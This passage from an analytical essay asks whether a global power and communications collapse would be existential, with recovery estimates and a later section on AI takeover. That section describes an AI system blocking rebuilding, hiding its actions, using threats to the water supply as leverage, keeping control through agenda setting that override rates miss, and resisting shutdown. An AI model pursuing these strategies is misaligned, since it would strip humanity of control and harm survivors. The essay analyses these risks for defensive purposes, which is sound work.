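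Rodriguez reports spending only one to ten hours on each of the essay's main questions, and the sources included popular books and interviews. But as few as 100 to 1,000 people might be enough to repopulate the world, so Rodriguez could have overestimated the number of survivors by a factor of a thousand without changing the conclusion for anything like Case 2.

### How long development has taken before

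Riris and colleagues (2024) combined radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies to estimate how populations rose and fell over the past 30,000 years. Populations usually recovered from a decline within 100 to 500 years, though the longest downturn lasted about 2,000. Societies that had been through more downturns tended to recover faster. Industrial civilization has been through almost none, so it might recover more slowly.

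Other studies measure how long societies took to develop in the first place. Zeder (2011) concluded that people in the Near East took about 2,000 years to go from first attempting farming to established agriculture. Wand and Hoyer (2024) studied 23 regions and found that simple farming communities typically took about 2,500 years to grow into large, complex states. Industrialization took roughly another 500 years, counting from when the share of Europeans working in agriculture began to fall. Together, these stages took about 5,000 years.

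That total covers how long each stage took where it succeeded, but leaves out the time before each stage began. *Homo sapiens* lived for 200,000 years or more without farming. Then, after the last glacial period ended and the climate became stable, people in several separate regions began farming within about 5,000 years of each other. This suggests that farming is fairly easy to develop in a good climate and may be nearly impossible in a bad one.

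It is harder to judge whether industry would return, because it began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and spread from there. Some historians think the Roman Empire or Song dynasty China came close to industrializing and was unlucky. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture that rewarded invention. One case is not enough to tell whether the Industrial Revolution came early or late relative to when it could have happened.

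Countries that industrialized later did so much faster. China cut the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80 percent to 25 percent in around 50 years, using technology that other countries had already developed. Survivors of Case 2 would be in a position somewhere between that of eighteenth-century Britain and that of twentieth-century China, because they would know what to build and often how to build it, but no industrial country would be left to sell them the machines.

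In *Update on civilizational collapse research*, Ladish (2020) concluded after several months of research that most plausible collapses would be temporary and that complete recovery would probably take between a few decades and a couple of hundred years. This is much more optimistic than the historical total. Ladish thinks recovery depends heavily on whether states survive, because only they can organize rebuilding on the necessary scale, and cites West Germany and Japan after the Second World War as examples. A commenter objected that Germany had lost only about 10 percent of its people and Japan 5 percent. Both countries also received help from an undamaged United States, so they are closer to Case 1 than to Case 2.

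### Rodriguez's estimate

The most detailed attempt to quantify recovery is another piece by Rodriguez, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* It pessimistically assumes that survivors have lost both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. Rodriguez expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it, so the main question is how long industry would take to return.

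Industry first appeared roughly 10,000 years after farming began. Rodriguez uses that as the expected wait if history ran again, and 90,000 years as a pessimistic alternative in which Britain was extremely lucky to industrialize when it did. Rodriguez then considers how much faster or slower people living among the remains of an industrial civilization would industrialize, and guesses at a range for each of five factors, where 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast.

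| Factor | Slow end | Fast end |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Knowledge in books and objects | 1.1 | 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 | 10 |
| Reluctance to use technology again | 0.9 | 1 |
| All five multiplied together | 2.7 | 90 |

Dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7 gives a best-case range of about 100 to 3,700 years. Dividing 90,000 years by the same numbers gives a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000.

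The estimate depends mostly on the institutions factor, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. The argument for it is that religions, legal ideas and the scientific method have outlasted most buildings and machines. If the factor were 1 instead of 5, the slowest recovery would take about 165,000 years instead of 33,000.

Rodriguez then asks whether humanity would last long enough. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to argue that the chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. If recovery takes *T* years, the chance of surviving until then is:

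(1 − 1/870,000)ᵀ

The probability that humanity survives until it recovers is 99.99 percent if recovery takes 100 years and 96.3 percent if it takes 33,000 years. Rodriguez gives a range of 97 to 99.99 percent. The lower figure fits a recovery time of 30,000 years, so the discrepancy is small.

A higher extinction rate makes a much bigger difference. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also calculated limits from the shorter record of *Homo sapiens* alone, and found that the yearly rate is likely below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The table applies the formula to all three rates.

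| Years until recovery | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 93% |
| 3,700 | 99.6% | 96% | 77% |
| 33,000 | 96.3% | 68% | 9% |

Rodriguez's table gives 32 percent where this one gives 9. The published figures seem to treat the recovery time as an average, so that some recoveries come much sooner. With an average of 30,000 years, the chance of recovering before going extinct is 14,000 ÷ (14,000 + 30,000), or 32 percent. The two methods give very different results at the highest extinction rate, 1 in 14,000, but at the lowest rate both give 96.3 percent for 33,000 years. The highest rate is an upper limit that the true natural rate is very unlikely to reach.

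A more serious limitation is that the calculation assumes recovery will always come if humanity survives long enough. It therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of a permanent obstacle, which is what Bostrom asks pessimists to explain. If there were a 10 percent chance of such an obstacle, the estimated chance of recovery would fall from 96.3 percent to about 87 percent. The extinction rate also covers only natural causes, while survivors might face leftover nuclear weapons or engineered diseases.

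Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that some parts were probably "substantially wrong". Other researchers were already building on it, and publication let people check it. By then Rodriguez thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than the draft implied, mainly because of climate change, but did not give a new figure. One more optimistic reader thought even hunter-gatherers could rebuild industry in about 200 years, because they would know what was possible and have examples to copy. A more pessimistic reader thought catastrophes of this kind would cause humanity to lose about 10 percent of its long-term potential.

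### Fuel and materials

Industrial Britain ran on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and people have since burned much of the most accessible fuel. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a book about rebuilding civilization from scratch, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that the easily accessible oil has basically gone. But a good deal of coal remains close to the surface in places such as China and Russia. Rodriguez points to a single surface mine in the United States that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850. The mine needs enormous machines to dig that fast, so its output is better evidence of how much coal is left than of how quickly survivors could mine it.

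Survivors could also burn charcoal, which burns hotter and cleaner than coal but requires a lot of forest. Dartnell answered "maybe" when asked whether people could build an industrial civilization without fossil fuels, but thought it would be extremely difficult. According to the Long Now Foundation's *how hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, he thought the most promising approach was to use wood for heat and renewables for electricity. Heat is the harder part, because smelting metal and making glass, cement and fertilizer all require high temperatures.

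A commenter on Rodriguez's draft described how expensive fuel could permanently prevent industrialization, not just delay it. If the economy grew more slowly than the population, each improvement would feed extra people without making anyone richer, and the society might never accumulate enough wealth to industrialize. This obstacle is plausible, but Rodriguez's account of farming suggests that survivors might overcome it. With good crop rotation, fertilizer made from manure and bones, and fairly simple tools, one farm worker could feed five other people, who would then be free to do other work. Survivors who understood contraception might also avoid the population growth that kept earlier societies poor.

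Metals are less of a problem, because using them doesn't destroy them. Even 1,000 years after a collapse, people could smelt the rusted frames of skyscrapers, and Dartnell considers heavily corroded metal a very rich ore. Concrete is harder to reuse. Sulfur, which people need to make the most important industrial acid, would be scarcer than in the nineteenth century, but survivors could extract it from pyrite, a common mineral.

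Rodriguez thinks there are probably enough resources for one recovery or a few, but is much less sure there are enough for many. Each industrial society would burn some of the remaining fuel and scatter metal and phosphorus where people could not easily collect them.

### Climate

Rodriguez became more pessimistic mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Humanity might therefore stagnate for a very long time without dying out. If the annual risk of extinction is 1 in 870,000, humanity has about a 71 percent chance of surviving 300,000 years of stagnation, but only about a 3 percent chance if the risk is 1 in 87,000.

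Global warming is a specific reason civilization might not recover, because it could make land unsuitable for farming. But the warming would have to be severe almost everywhere, since farming could spread again from any region that stayed suitable. It would also need a cause other than the blackout. Power stations, factories and cars would burn far less fuel in Case 2, which would slow further warming. If Case 2 happened in a world that was already dangerously hot, recovery would be less likely, but the climate would be part of the reason.

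The climate could also turn cold again. It has been unusually stable for the past 10,000 years, but a recovery that took 33,000 years might overlap with another glacial period. A quick recovery would avoid most of this risk.

### Skills and knowledge

Earlier societies have lost useful skills even when they had good examples to copy. Rodriguez mentions islanders in Vanuatu who forgot how to build seagoing canoes, and Europeans who lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without being able to make the material properly. Small populations are especially vulnerable. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, so a craft declines unless there are enough pupils that a few surpass the teacher.

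Books could preserve the knowledge needed for recovery. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez counts around 80,000 in countries that would probably escape a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. The most valuable ideas can often be stated briefly. Dartnell would choose to pass on germ theory, which holds that invisible organisms cause disease, along with instructions for making a microscope. Ancient Romans could have built a microscope if they had known how, and Dartnell once made glass in a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash.

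Dartnell is less confident that ordinary libraries could guide rebuilding. A modern textbook may explain how a factory makes something but assume the reader can buy every tool and ingredient. Survivors would need instructions for the steps leading up to modern production. They might also lack the practical skill that surgeons and machinists learn from one another and seldom write down. Much recent knowledge exists mainly on computers, so people could not read it until they had power and working machines again.

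Surviving objects would fill some of the gaps. Rodriguez gives the example of the precision screw, which machinists need to make accurate machines. Inventors took 200 to 300 years to perfect it, but survivors could take one from an old workshop and use it to cut more. They could also study a car engine or a generator to learn how its parts fit together, even if they couldn't yet make the steel.

These arguments come from a small group of people. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's work, and Rodriguez's draft draws heavily on Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, so the two are not independent sources of support. Nobody has tried to rebuild technology from scratch on a serious scale. Dartnell once proposed a television series in which engineers and scientists would attempt it on an island, but no broadcaster made it.

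A large loss of population could also slow progress by leaving fewer people to invent things and too few customers to make inventions profitable. Geruso and Spears argue in *Depopulation and Longtermism* that populations do not automatically grow back and that technological progress depends on their size. Fertility is already low in much of the world, but this is associated with cities, schooling and contraception, and it isn't clear that it would persist among subsistence farmers. A rebuilding society would also need fewer inventors at first, because most of what it needed would already exist in some form.

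### Values and repeated dangers

A recovered civilization might be worse than the present one. People who had lived through years of hunger and fighting might trust one another less, and harsher governments might have been more likely to survive. One of Rodriguez's commenters worried that the values of such a society could become permanent if people later built them into powerful AI systems.

On the invented value scale from the earlier example, if a recovered world were worth 90 instead of 100, a world that never recovered were worth 5, and the chance of recovery were 96.3 percent, the collapse would reduce expected value by 13 percent instead of 3.5 percent. For the loss to exceed 50 percent, the recovered world would have to be worth only about half as much as a world without the collapse. That could happen, but showing that survivors would have some worse attitudes is not enough to establish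 it. A collapse might also weaken some present-day tyrannies or make people more careful.

Survivors might decide that technology had caused their troubles and refuse to rebuild it. Rodriguez finds a permanent refusal implausible, because every group would have to keep to it for thousands of years, even though any group that abandoned it would become richer and better armed. Enforcing a worldwide ban would require advanced technology.

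A recovered civilization would again face nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced AI. People today haven't got through those dangers either, so facing them after a collapse isn't necessarily an added risk. Suppose a civilization at the present level has a 60 percent chance of reaching lasting safety, whether or not it has collapsed before. A collapse with a 96.3 percent chance of recovery would then lower humanity's overall chance only from 60 to 58 percent. But the rebuilders might also have to face dangers that people have already survived, such as the Cold War. If they had an 80 percent chance of getting through those, the overall chance would fall to 46 percent.

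A civilization that recovered might collapse again, perhaps several times. Bostrom's conditions make an endless cycle unlikely, but even a few collapses could do harm if each left fewer resources for the next recovery. Bostrom also argues that if civilizations commonly rose and fell many times with similar populations, it would be surprising to find ourselves in the first one. This might suggest that either extinction or a lasting transformation is more likely than it seems, though philosophers disagree about how much such reasoning can prove.

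### Recovery from Case 2

Survivors of Case 2 would start from a much better position than the hunter-gatherers in Rodriguez's draft. The loss of power and communications would leave farmland, books, metals and most buildings intact. By contrast, a nuclear war would burn cities and contaminate land, and a nuclear winter could then cool much of the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30 degrees Celsius. In Case 2, farmers could plant ordinary crops in the first spring, though without factory-made fertilizer they would harvest much less.

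Survivors would also include people who knew how the old systems worked. A hydroelectric plant with a few experienced operators could supply a nearby town even if the national grid stayed down for decades, and the town could use the power to repair pumps and run machine tools. Damaged transformers would slow the return of large grids, but workshops could begin by building small, simple transformers. If that happened in a few dozen places, people would not have to reinvent industry, and the thousands of years that earlier societies took to industrialize would have little bearing on how long recovery took.

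The advantage would fade. Rodriguez expects leftover gasoline to go bad after about five years and diesel after about ten. Wooden houses would last for decades and reinforced concrete for centuries. Skilled workers would retire or die, and Rodriguez thinks recovery would become much harder once nobody remembered how the systems had worked, so the first 30 or 40 years would matter most. A lot would also depend on how many people died in the first years and whether any governments survived, because an intact transformer factory is not much use if its engineers have starved or people from a neighboring town keep stealing its copper.

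Some of the infrastructure left intact could endanger survivors. Missiles and collections of dangerous germs would remain, with fewer people to guard them. If a flaw in widely used software had caused the collapse, restarting the old equipment might trigger the flaw again, although survivors would have a strong reason to look for it.

Even on pessimistic assumptions, Case 2 is therefore hard to classify as existential *ex ante*. In the earlier example, a collapse destroyed at least half of expected value only if the chance of recovery was below about 47 percent. For the chance to fall that low, recovery would have to take about 650,000 years at an extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 10,500 years at a rate of 1 in 14,000. The second figure is within Rodriguez's pessimistic range, but it is very slow for people who begin with libraries and scrap steel. A permanent obstacle to recovery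 could also lower the chance that far. With a recovery time of 33,000 years and the lower extinction rate, the chance of such an obstacle would have to be about 51 percent.

Expensive fuel and a ruined climate are the most plausible permanent obstacles, but on present evidence neither seems likely enough to bring the chance of such an obstacle close to that figure. Survivors could also move to a cooler region or find another source of heat, and neither obstacle would change in response. An AI system that kept destroying whatever people repaired, however, could adapt to their efforts.

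## When an AI system prevents recovery or keeps control

Estimates of rebuilding time assume that the cause of the disaster has ended. A solar storm passes, and a hacker who has blacked out a country eventually gets caught or gives up. In Case 3 the cause stays active, so survivors can't assume that they will recover given enough time. In Case 4 an AI system keeps control without damaging anything.

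### What a permanent blockade requires

Case 3 is more than a longer version of Case 2 only if four things are true:

- The AI system survives the disruption.
- It keeps acting without human help.
- It has a reason to stop people from rebuilding.
- It can stop them everywhere, for as long as it takes.

Survival seems easy for an AI system, because software can copy itself to many computers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which officials and analysts advised an imaginary US president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread through computers worldwide and begun taking over factories. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, and questioned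 whether the government could shut down the affected machines.

The designers wrote that spread into the scenario, so the exercises are better evidence of how prepared officials feel than of what AI agents could do. The scenario is also hard to apply to Case 3, in which every continent loses power and communications, because an AI system running in data centers would lose them too. Backup generators need fuel, and surviving copies could not coordinate without a network. The system would have to keep some power stations and data links running for itself, and guarding those is much harder than hiding a file because survivors could find lit sites from a distance.

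Governments might deliberately cause a blackout to stop such a system. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses to an AI that has spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, and deploying specialized AI tools against it. The first two would do some of the damage in Case 2 in order to prevent Case 3, which makes sense only if people could recover from the damage but not from the AI.

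### Electricity, chips and repairs

An AI system that survived the first months would still depend on hardware that wears out. If 10 percent of its processors failed each year and it could not replace them, about 35 percent would still work after ten years and about half a percent after 50. The 10 percent rate is only an illustration, but a lower rate would only delay the result. Making advanced chips requires very pure materials, machines from a handful of suppliers and thousands of specialized workers, and a worldwide blackout would stop nearly all of that production.

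Robots could in principle do the work instead. Factories already use millions of them, but most are fixed arms that repeat a task people have set up. Mobile robots are becoming more common, and RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving as the bodies of hostile AI systems. A hijacked robot might do a lot of harm on the first day, but keeping an AI system running for decades would require robots that could mine, refine, manufacture and repair, including repairing one another. As of 2026, no major industry does all this without people.

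With current technology, then, a blockade would probably break down within decades. This objection would be much weaker if factories could make chips and robots without human workers. Progress in writing software or planning attacks doesn't by itself bring such factories closer, though AI that is good at engineering might help design them.

The system might not need robots if people worked for it. 80,000 Hours' *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?* lists payment, persuasion and threats among the ways an AI system could influence people. After a worldwide collapse, a system that controlled a working power plant could offer electricity and food, and some hungry survivors would presumably accept. But its workers could strike or damage the equipment, so the system would have to keep them loyal or frightened for generations.

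### Motive and reach

An AI system could have a reason to block rebuilding even if it had no goal of harming people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that resources, continued operation and freedom of action may help a system pursue a different objective, although they stress that not every capable AI must seek power. Survivors with working factories could switch the system off or build a rival, and either would interfere with its objective.

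The same reasoning counts against causing the blackout at all. A system that needs electricity and chips would usually gain more by controlling the grid than by wrecking it, so Case 4 is a more natural goal than Case 3 for a system that plans well. A system might still wreck the grid if people were about to shut it down, or a fault might cause it to block repairs. For example, security software might mistake every repair crew for an intruder and lock them out. The incidents of 2026 are closer to that kind of narrow mistake than to a bid for lasting control. Engineers would have a good chance of getting around a fault that did not adapt to them.

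Blocking repairs everywhere would be hard even for a capable system. If survivors tried to rebuild in 100 separate places, and the system had a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt in a given year, it would have only about a 37 percent chance of stopping them all that year, assuming the attempts were independent. It would not have to stop every attempt, because one working town would not amount to a recovered civilization and the system could destroy it later. But it would have to keep towns from growing too strong for it to defeat.

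The blockade would also have to last an extremely long time. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 870,000 a year, and people recovered whenever the blockade ended, its chance of breaking down would have to be less than about one in a million a year. Only then would the chance of recovery fall below the earlier 47 percent threshold.

The blockade could fail much sooner and still be existential if it also made extinction more likely. Survivors living in small, poor groups might face an extinction risk of, say, 1 in 1,000 a year. The system would then only have to outlast the people, so a yearly breakdown risk below about 1 in 1,100 would be enough. It would still have to run for about 1,100 years on average, which no system could do without a way to replace its parts.

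The four premises are correlated. A system that could build its own chips would probably also have the robots to patrol a continent, so multiplying the premises' probabilities as if they were independent would understate the chance of a permanent blockade. For the same reason, the lack of automated industry weakens several premises at once.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND examined a more extreme possibility in its 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove this. They asked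 only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

The team considered how AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change:

- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world.
- Pathogens were a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than enough to revive the species. A combination of diseases might come closer to killing everyone, but the system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
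- Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places, perhaps near the poles. Much more powerful industrial greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable if an AI system had enough of them produced without anyone stopping it.

The team concluded that none of this could happen by accident and that an AI system would need four capabilities. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating once those people were gone. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the last capability as being able to "survive and operate without human maintainers". This matters because the first wave of deaths would leave survivors, and the system would have to pursue them while the society that supplied its electricity was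 falling apart.

Infrastructure failure was not one of the study's three scenarios. The study suggests that it would, if anything, hinder the attacker, since a wider collapse would force the system to manage without people sooner. But the findings don't transfer directly to Case 3. To cause extinction, a system has to find every group of survivors but needs to succeed only once, whereas a blockade can leave millions of people alive but has to be maintained indefinitely.

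An AI system might get around that problem by creating an obstacle that outlasted it. Some of the greenhouse gases, for example, stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years without maintenance. Anyone who survived that long could still rebuild, so the obstacle would be permanent only if it killed everyone. Vermeer thinks it is plausible that someone could create an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. So although the team found extinction very hard to bring about, it did not get the reassuring answer it had expected.

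### Losing control while everything works

Case 4 can happen without an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilization by repeatedly choosing AI for jobs it does better or more cheaply than a person.

They argue that large institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. An electricity company needs engineers to run its equipment and households to pay its bills, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because it has always existed. They cite states that live on oil revenue as a partial exception, since these states depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them.

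AI could make infrastructure companies less dependent on people as workers and customers. In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. If AI systems did most of the work, workers would lose most of that labor income unless governments redistributed it. An electricity company would no longer need many engineers, and data centers might become its most important customers. Its managers could keep following the law and serving households while having less and less reason to care what households wanted.

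Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem to the state. Citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. With automated police and soldiers, the government could also stop worrying about its forces refusing orders. Past tyrannies needed people to staff them, and they tended to fall if they failed to meet basic human needs. An automated state might not have this weakness, which is the main reason to think the loss could be permanent.

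Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people may stay rich but have a shrinking say in what the economy does. In the more extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. The economy might then stop maintaining the infrastructure that people need to survive, so homes could lose power while nearby data centers still had plenty. People would have lost control long before this infrastructure failure.

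Relative disempowerment could be existential even if infrastructure kept working. Suppose the world economy grew by 3 percent a year for 200 years, to about 370 times its present size, while the part that people controlled or benefited from stayed the same size. Nobody would be poorer, but humanity would have lost 99.7 percent of what it could have had. Whether this counts as a catastrophe depends on how valuable the activity in the rest of the economy was. Kulveit and colleagues imagine enormous computing projects with goals irrelevant to humans.

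### How people might fail to notice

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes a mathematical model of this process by Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon. The model tracks which groups of people and AI systems can settle a decision, and how those groups change. People can lose influence in three ways. In the simplest, an organization automates a decision and leaves them out. In another, AI systems in effect become voting members. If a board of five people decided by majority which power lines to repair first, and six AI systems joined it, the people could no longer win a vote on their own, even if they all agreed.

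Boudreaux and Moon use the term "agenda control" for cases where an AI system has no vote but chooses the options. A grid operator might pick freely among three repair plans without knowing that the software had discarded a fourth. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide, and is developing "agency audits" to assess new models. But override rates could fail to reveal agenda control, because an operator might reject the recommended plan every day and still see only the options the software offered.

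Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might never regain control. The AI systems would have to hand it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. The last two seem weaker reasons to expect a permanent loss. Survivors of a collapse could relearn lost skills from books over a few generations, and people in Case 4 would have better schools. High costs could delay the removal of AI for a very long time, but they would make it impossible only if they kept rising or if something punished every attempt. A permanent Case 4 therefore seems to need a system that goes on resisting, as Case 3 does, though in Case 4 the system would at least have working factories and power stations to support it.

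### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues admit that people might notice the process and try to stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that their paper gives this far too little weight. It describes many feedback loops that make matters worse, such as companies using their profits to weaken regulation, but almost none that slow the process. Jedlička cites the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and recent strikes in which writers demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier generations.

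Countries may also take different paths. Jedlička expects the European Union's labor protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy to produce different results from the looser American approach. If so, a loss of control in one country would not be global, and people elsewhere could see what had gone wrong.

These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly, but they don't rule it out. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and the worry is that this need could disappear. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, when the harm is still hard to see. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can compete with the rest, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that the strongest economies would be those where people had the least power.

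Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power even if they own the AI systems and the systems do as they are told. On ownership, they cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also argue that obedience is not enough, because each system could do exactly what its company or ministry asked while the overall result drifted away from what people wanted.

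How likely this is remains a matter of judgment. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover at 50 percent, but that is a personal estimate that no model supports. They think people can still prevent the outcome, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

### Catastrophe or means of takeover

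In Case 3, the existential catastrophe could be the blackout itself or a takeover that uses the blackout as a weapon. 80,000 Hours takes something like the second view when it lists attacks on food and water among the ways an AI system could gain destructive power. On that view, the ability to threaten people is what matters. A system that could credibly threaten to cut off the water might get what it wanted without cutting it off, and the result would look like Case 4.

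The argument for calling the blackout itself the catastrophe is that the takeover might have failed without it. People with electricity and communications can find a rogue system, warn one another and cut it off. If the blackout prevents them from doing so, it is a cause of the takeover.

The expected-value definition can support either answer, depending on when people lose their chance of regaining control. Suppose the future is worth 100 if they regain it and 5 if they don't (all the numbers in this example are invented). In the first version below, people still have a good chance after the AI system escapes, and the blackout ruins it. In the second, the escape has already removed most of that chance before the blackout.

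| | Chance of regaining control after the escape | Chance after the blackout | Expected value lost in the escape | Share of the remainder lost in the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blackout decides the outcome | 50% | 5% | 47.5% | 81% |
| The escape decides the outcome | 5% | 1% | 90% | 39% |

With a threshold of 50 percent, only the blackout counts as existential in the first row, and only the escape does in the second. The second row seems closer to most takeover stories, in which the system acts openly once it is confident of winning. But a system that acted too early, or was about to be shut down, would fit the first row.

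If the blackout determines the outcome, safeguards on infrastructure could prevent an existential catastrophe. The players in the RAND exercises wanted backup systems, secure communications, manual controls and a response plan ready before the crisis. They thought stronger cyberdefenses for critical infrastructure were worth having no matter who was behind the attack. The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that defenses able to stop a superintelligence during a takeover attempt would also protect people from a state or company that used an obedient one to seize power.

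If the outcome depends on whether an AI system escapes control, the important safeguards are those on the AI itself, because a stronger grid would help too late. Developers could limit what their systems can access and test them before release. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) describes a US House bill, the Kill Switch Act, that would require the biggest AI firms to be able to disable their systems quickly. Sienicki and Sienicki doubt that a simple off switch would be enough, partly because an AI system can run in many places and people may depend on it.

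An off switch for an AI system that runs the grid is a practical safeguard only if the utility can still run its equipment by hand. If nobody else can run the grid, switching the system off causes a blackout, and officials may hesitate until it is too late.

Case 4 needs a different response, because there may be no attack to repel and no moment when switching off the AI seems justified. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that gradual loss of control has no single cause or defining event, so much of the response has to come after AI is in use, in how society adapts to it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own and taxing the revenue they generate. They expect these limits to help only temporarily, since companies and countries could profit by evading them. Stronger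 infrastructure could even make Case 4 worse. If a utility secured its controls against intruders but left an AI system in charge of the passwords, people would find it harder to take the controls back.

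## Damage that accumulates, and disruption as a risk factor

A country that recovers from the week-long blackout in Case 1 could still be weaker when the next one comes. If the power failed for a week every other year, people might not recover from the accumulated damage, even if they could recover from any single blackout. A blackout could also lead to a war or a dictatorship that continues after the power is fully restored. Researchers have developed the first idea into a theory of how AI could cause a collapse, and the second into a way of measuring indirect risk.

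### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing about AI and existential risk describes one overwhelming event. In the standard example, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes over factories, power grids and everything else to make more of them. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), and quotes Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

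Kasirzadeh's alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to cope, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change works similarly, since no single emission of greenhouse gas matters much but the total does.

This kind of harm is hard to classify under definitions of existential catastrophe that apply to one event at a time. Suppose each disruption destroyed 5 percent of the future's remaining expected value. No single disruption would come near the 50 percent threshold, but 14 of them would together destroy more than half the value. An analyst could avoid the problem by treating the whole series as one event. Ord's decisive moment is harder to identify in such a series, though the final trigger might qualify.

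### How small harms could build up

Kasirzadeh treats the world as a network of connected systems and concentrates on the economy, politics and the military. A disturbance in one place, such as a bug in one AI model, spreads to systems that depend on that model, much as a power failure spreads between utilities. It can grow as it spreads if one AI system builds on another's mistake or if the effects feed back on themselves. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. As the pressure increases, the network may eventually cross a threshold and change abruptly.

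In the decisive version, a superintelligence can reach almost every system and meets no effective resistance. In the accumulative version, each AI system affects only some parts of society, and people at first correct much of the damage. Kasirzadeh draws the severity of disruption as a rising zigzag, with dips for partial recoveries. The line keeps rising because each disruption uses up some of the capacity people need to deal with the next one. The graph is illustrative, and its time axis has no units.

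### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh imagines a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI runs much of daily life by 2040, including mirrors and refrigerators. Fakes are so common that rational public debate is hardly possible, and even a message from a friend may not be real. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to launch increasingly sophisticated attacks on power grids and communication networks. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

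Democracies now watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Political obstacles and corporate resistance to taxes have prevented an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technology and financial systems.

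Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Already unstable financial markets collapse. Protests and riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in health care and communications start making more serious errors as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely difficult and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

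The trigger in this story, an attack on three continents' grids, would be far larger than Case 1 and could be a global catastrophe even if the society of 2040 were healthy. To show that the earlier harms mattered, one would have to compare the effects of the same attack on a healthy society and a weakened one. The comparison would probably support Kasirzadeh to some extent, because rebuilding depends heavily on whether governments survive and people cooperate. But the story ends at war and disorder, without any account of what would keep the survivors from ever rebuilding.

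### Polycrisis

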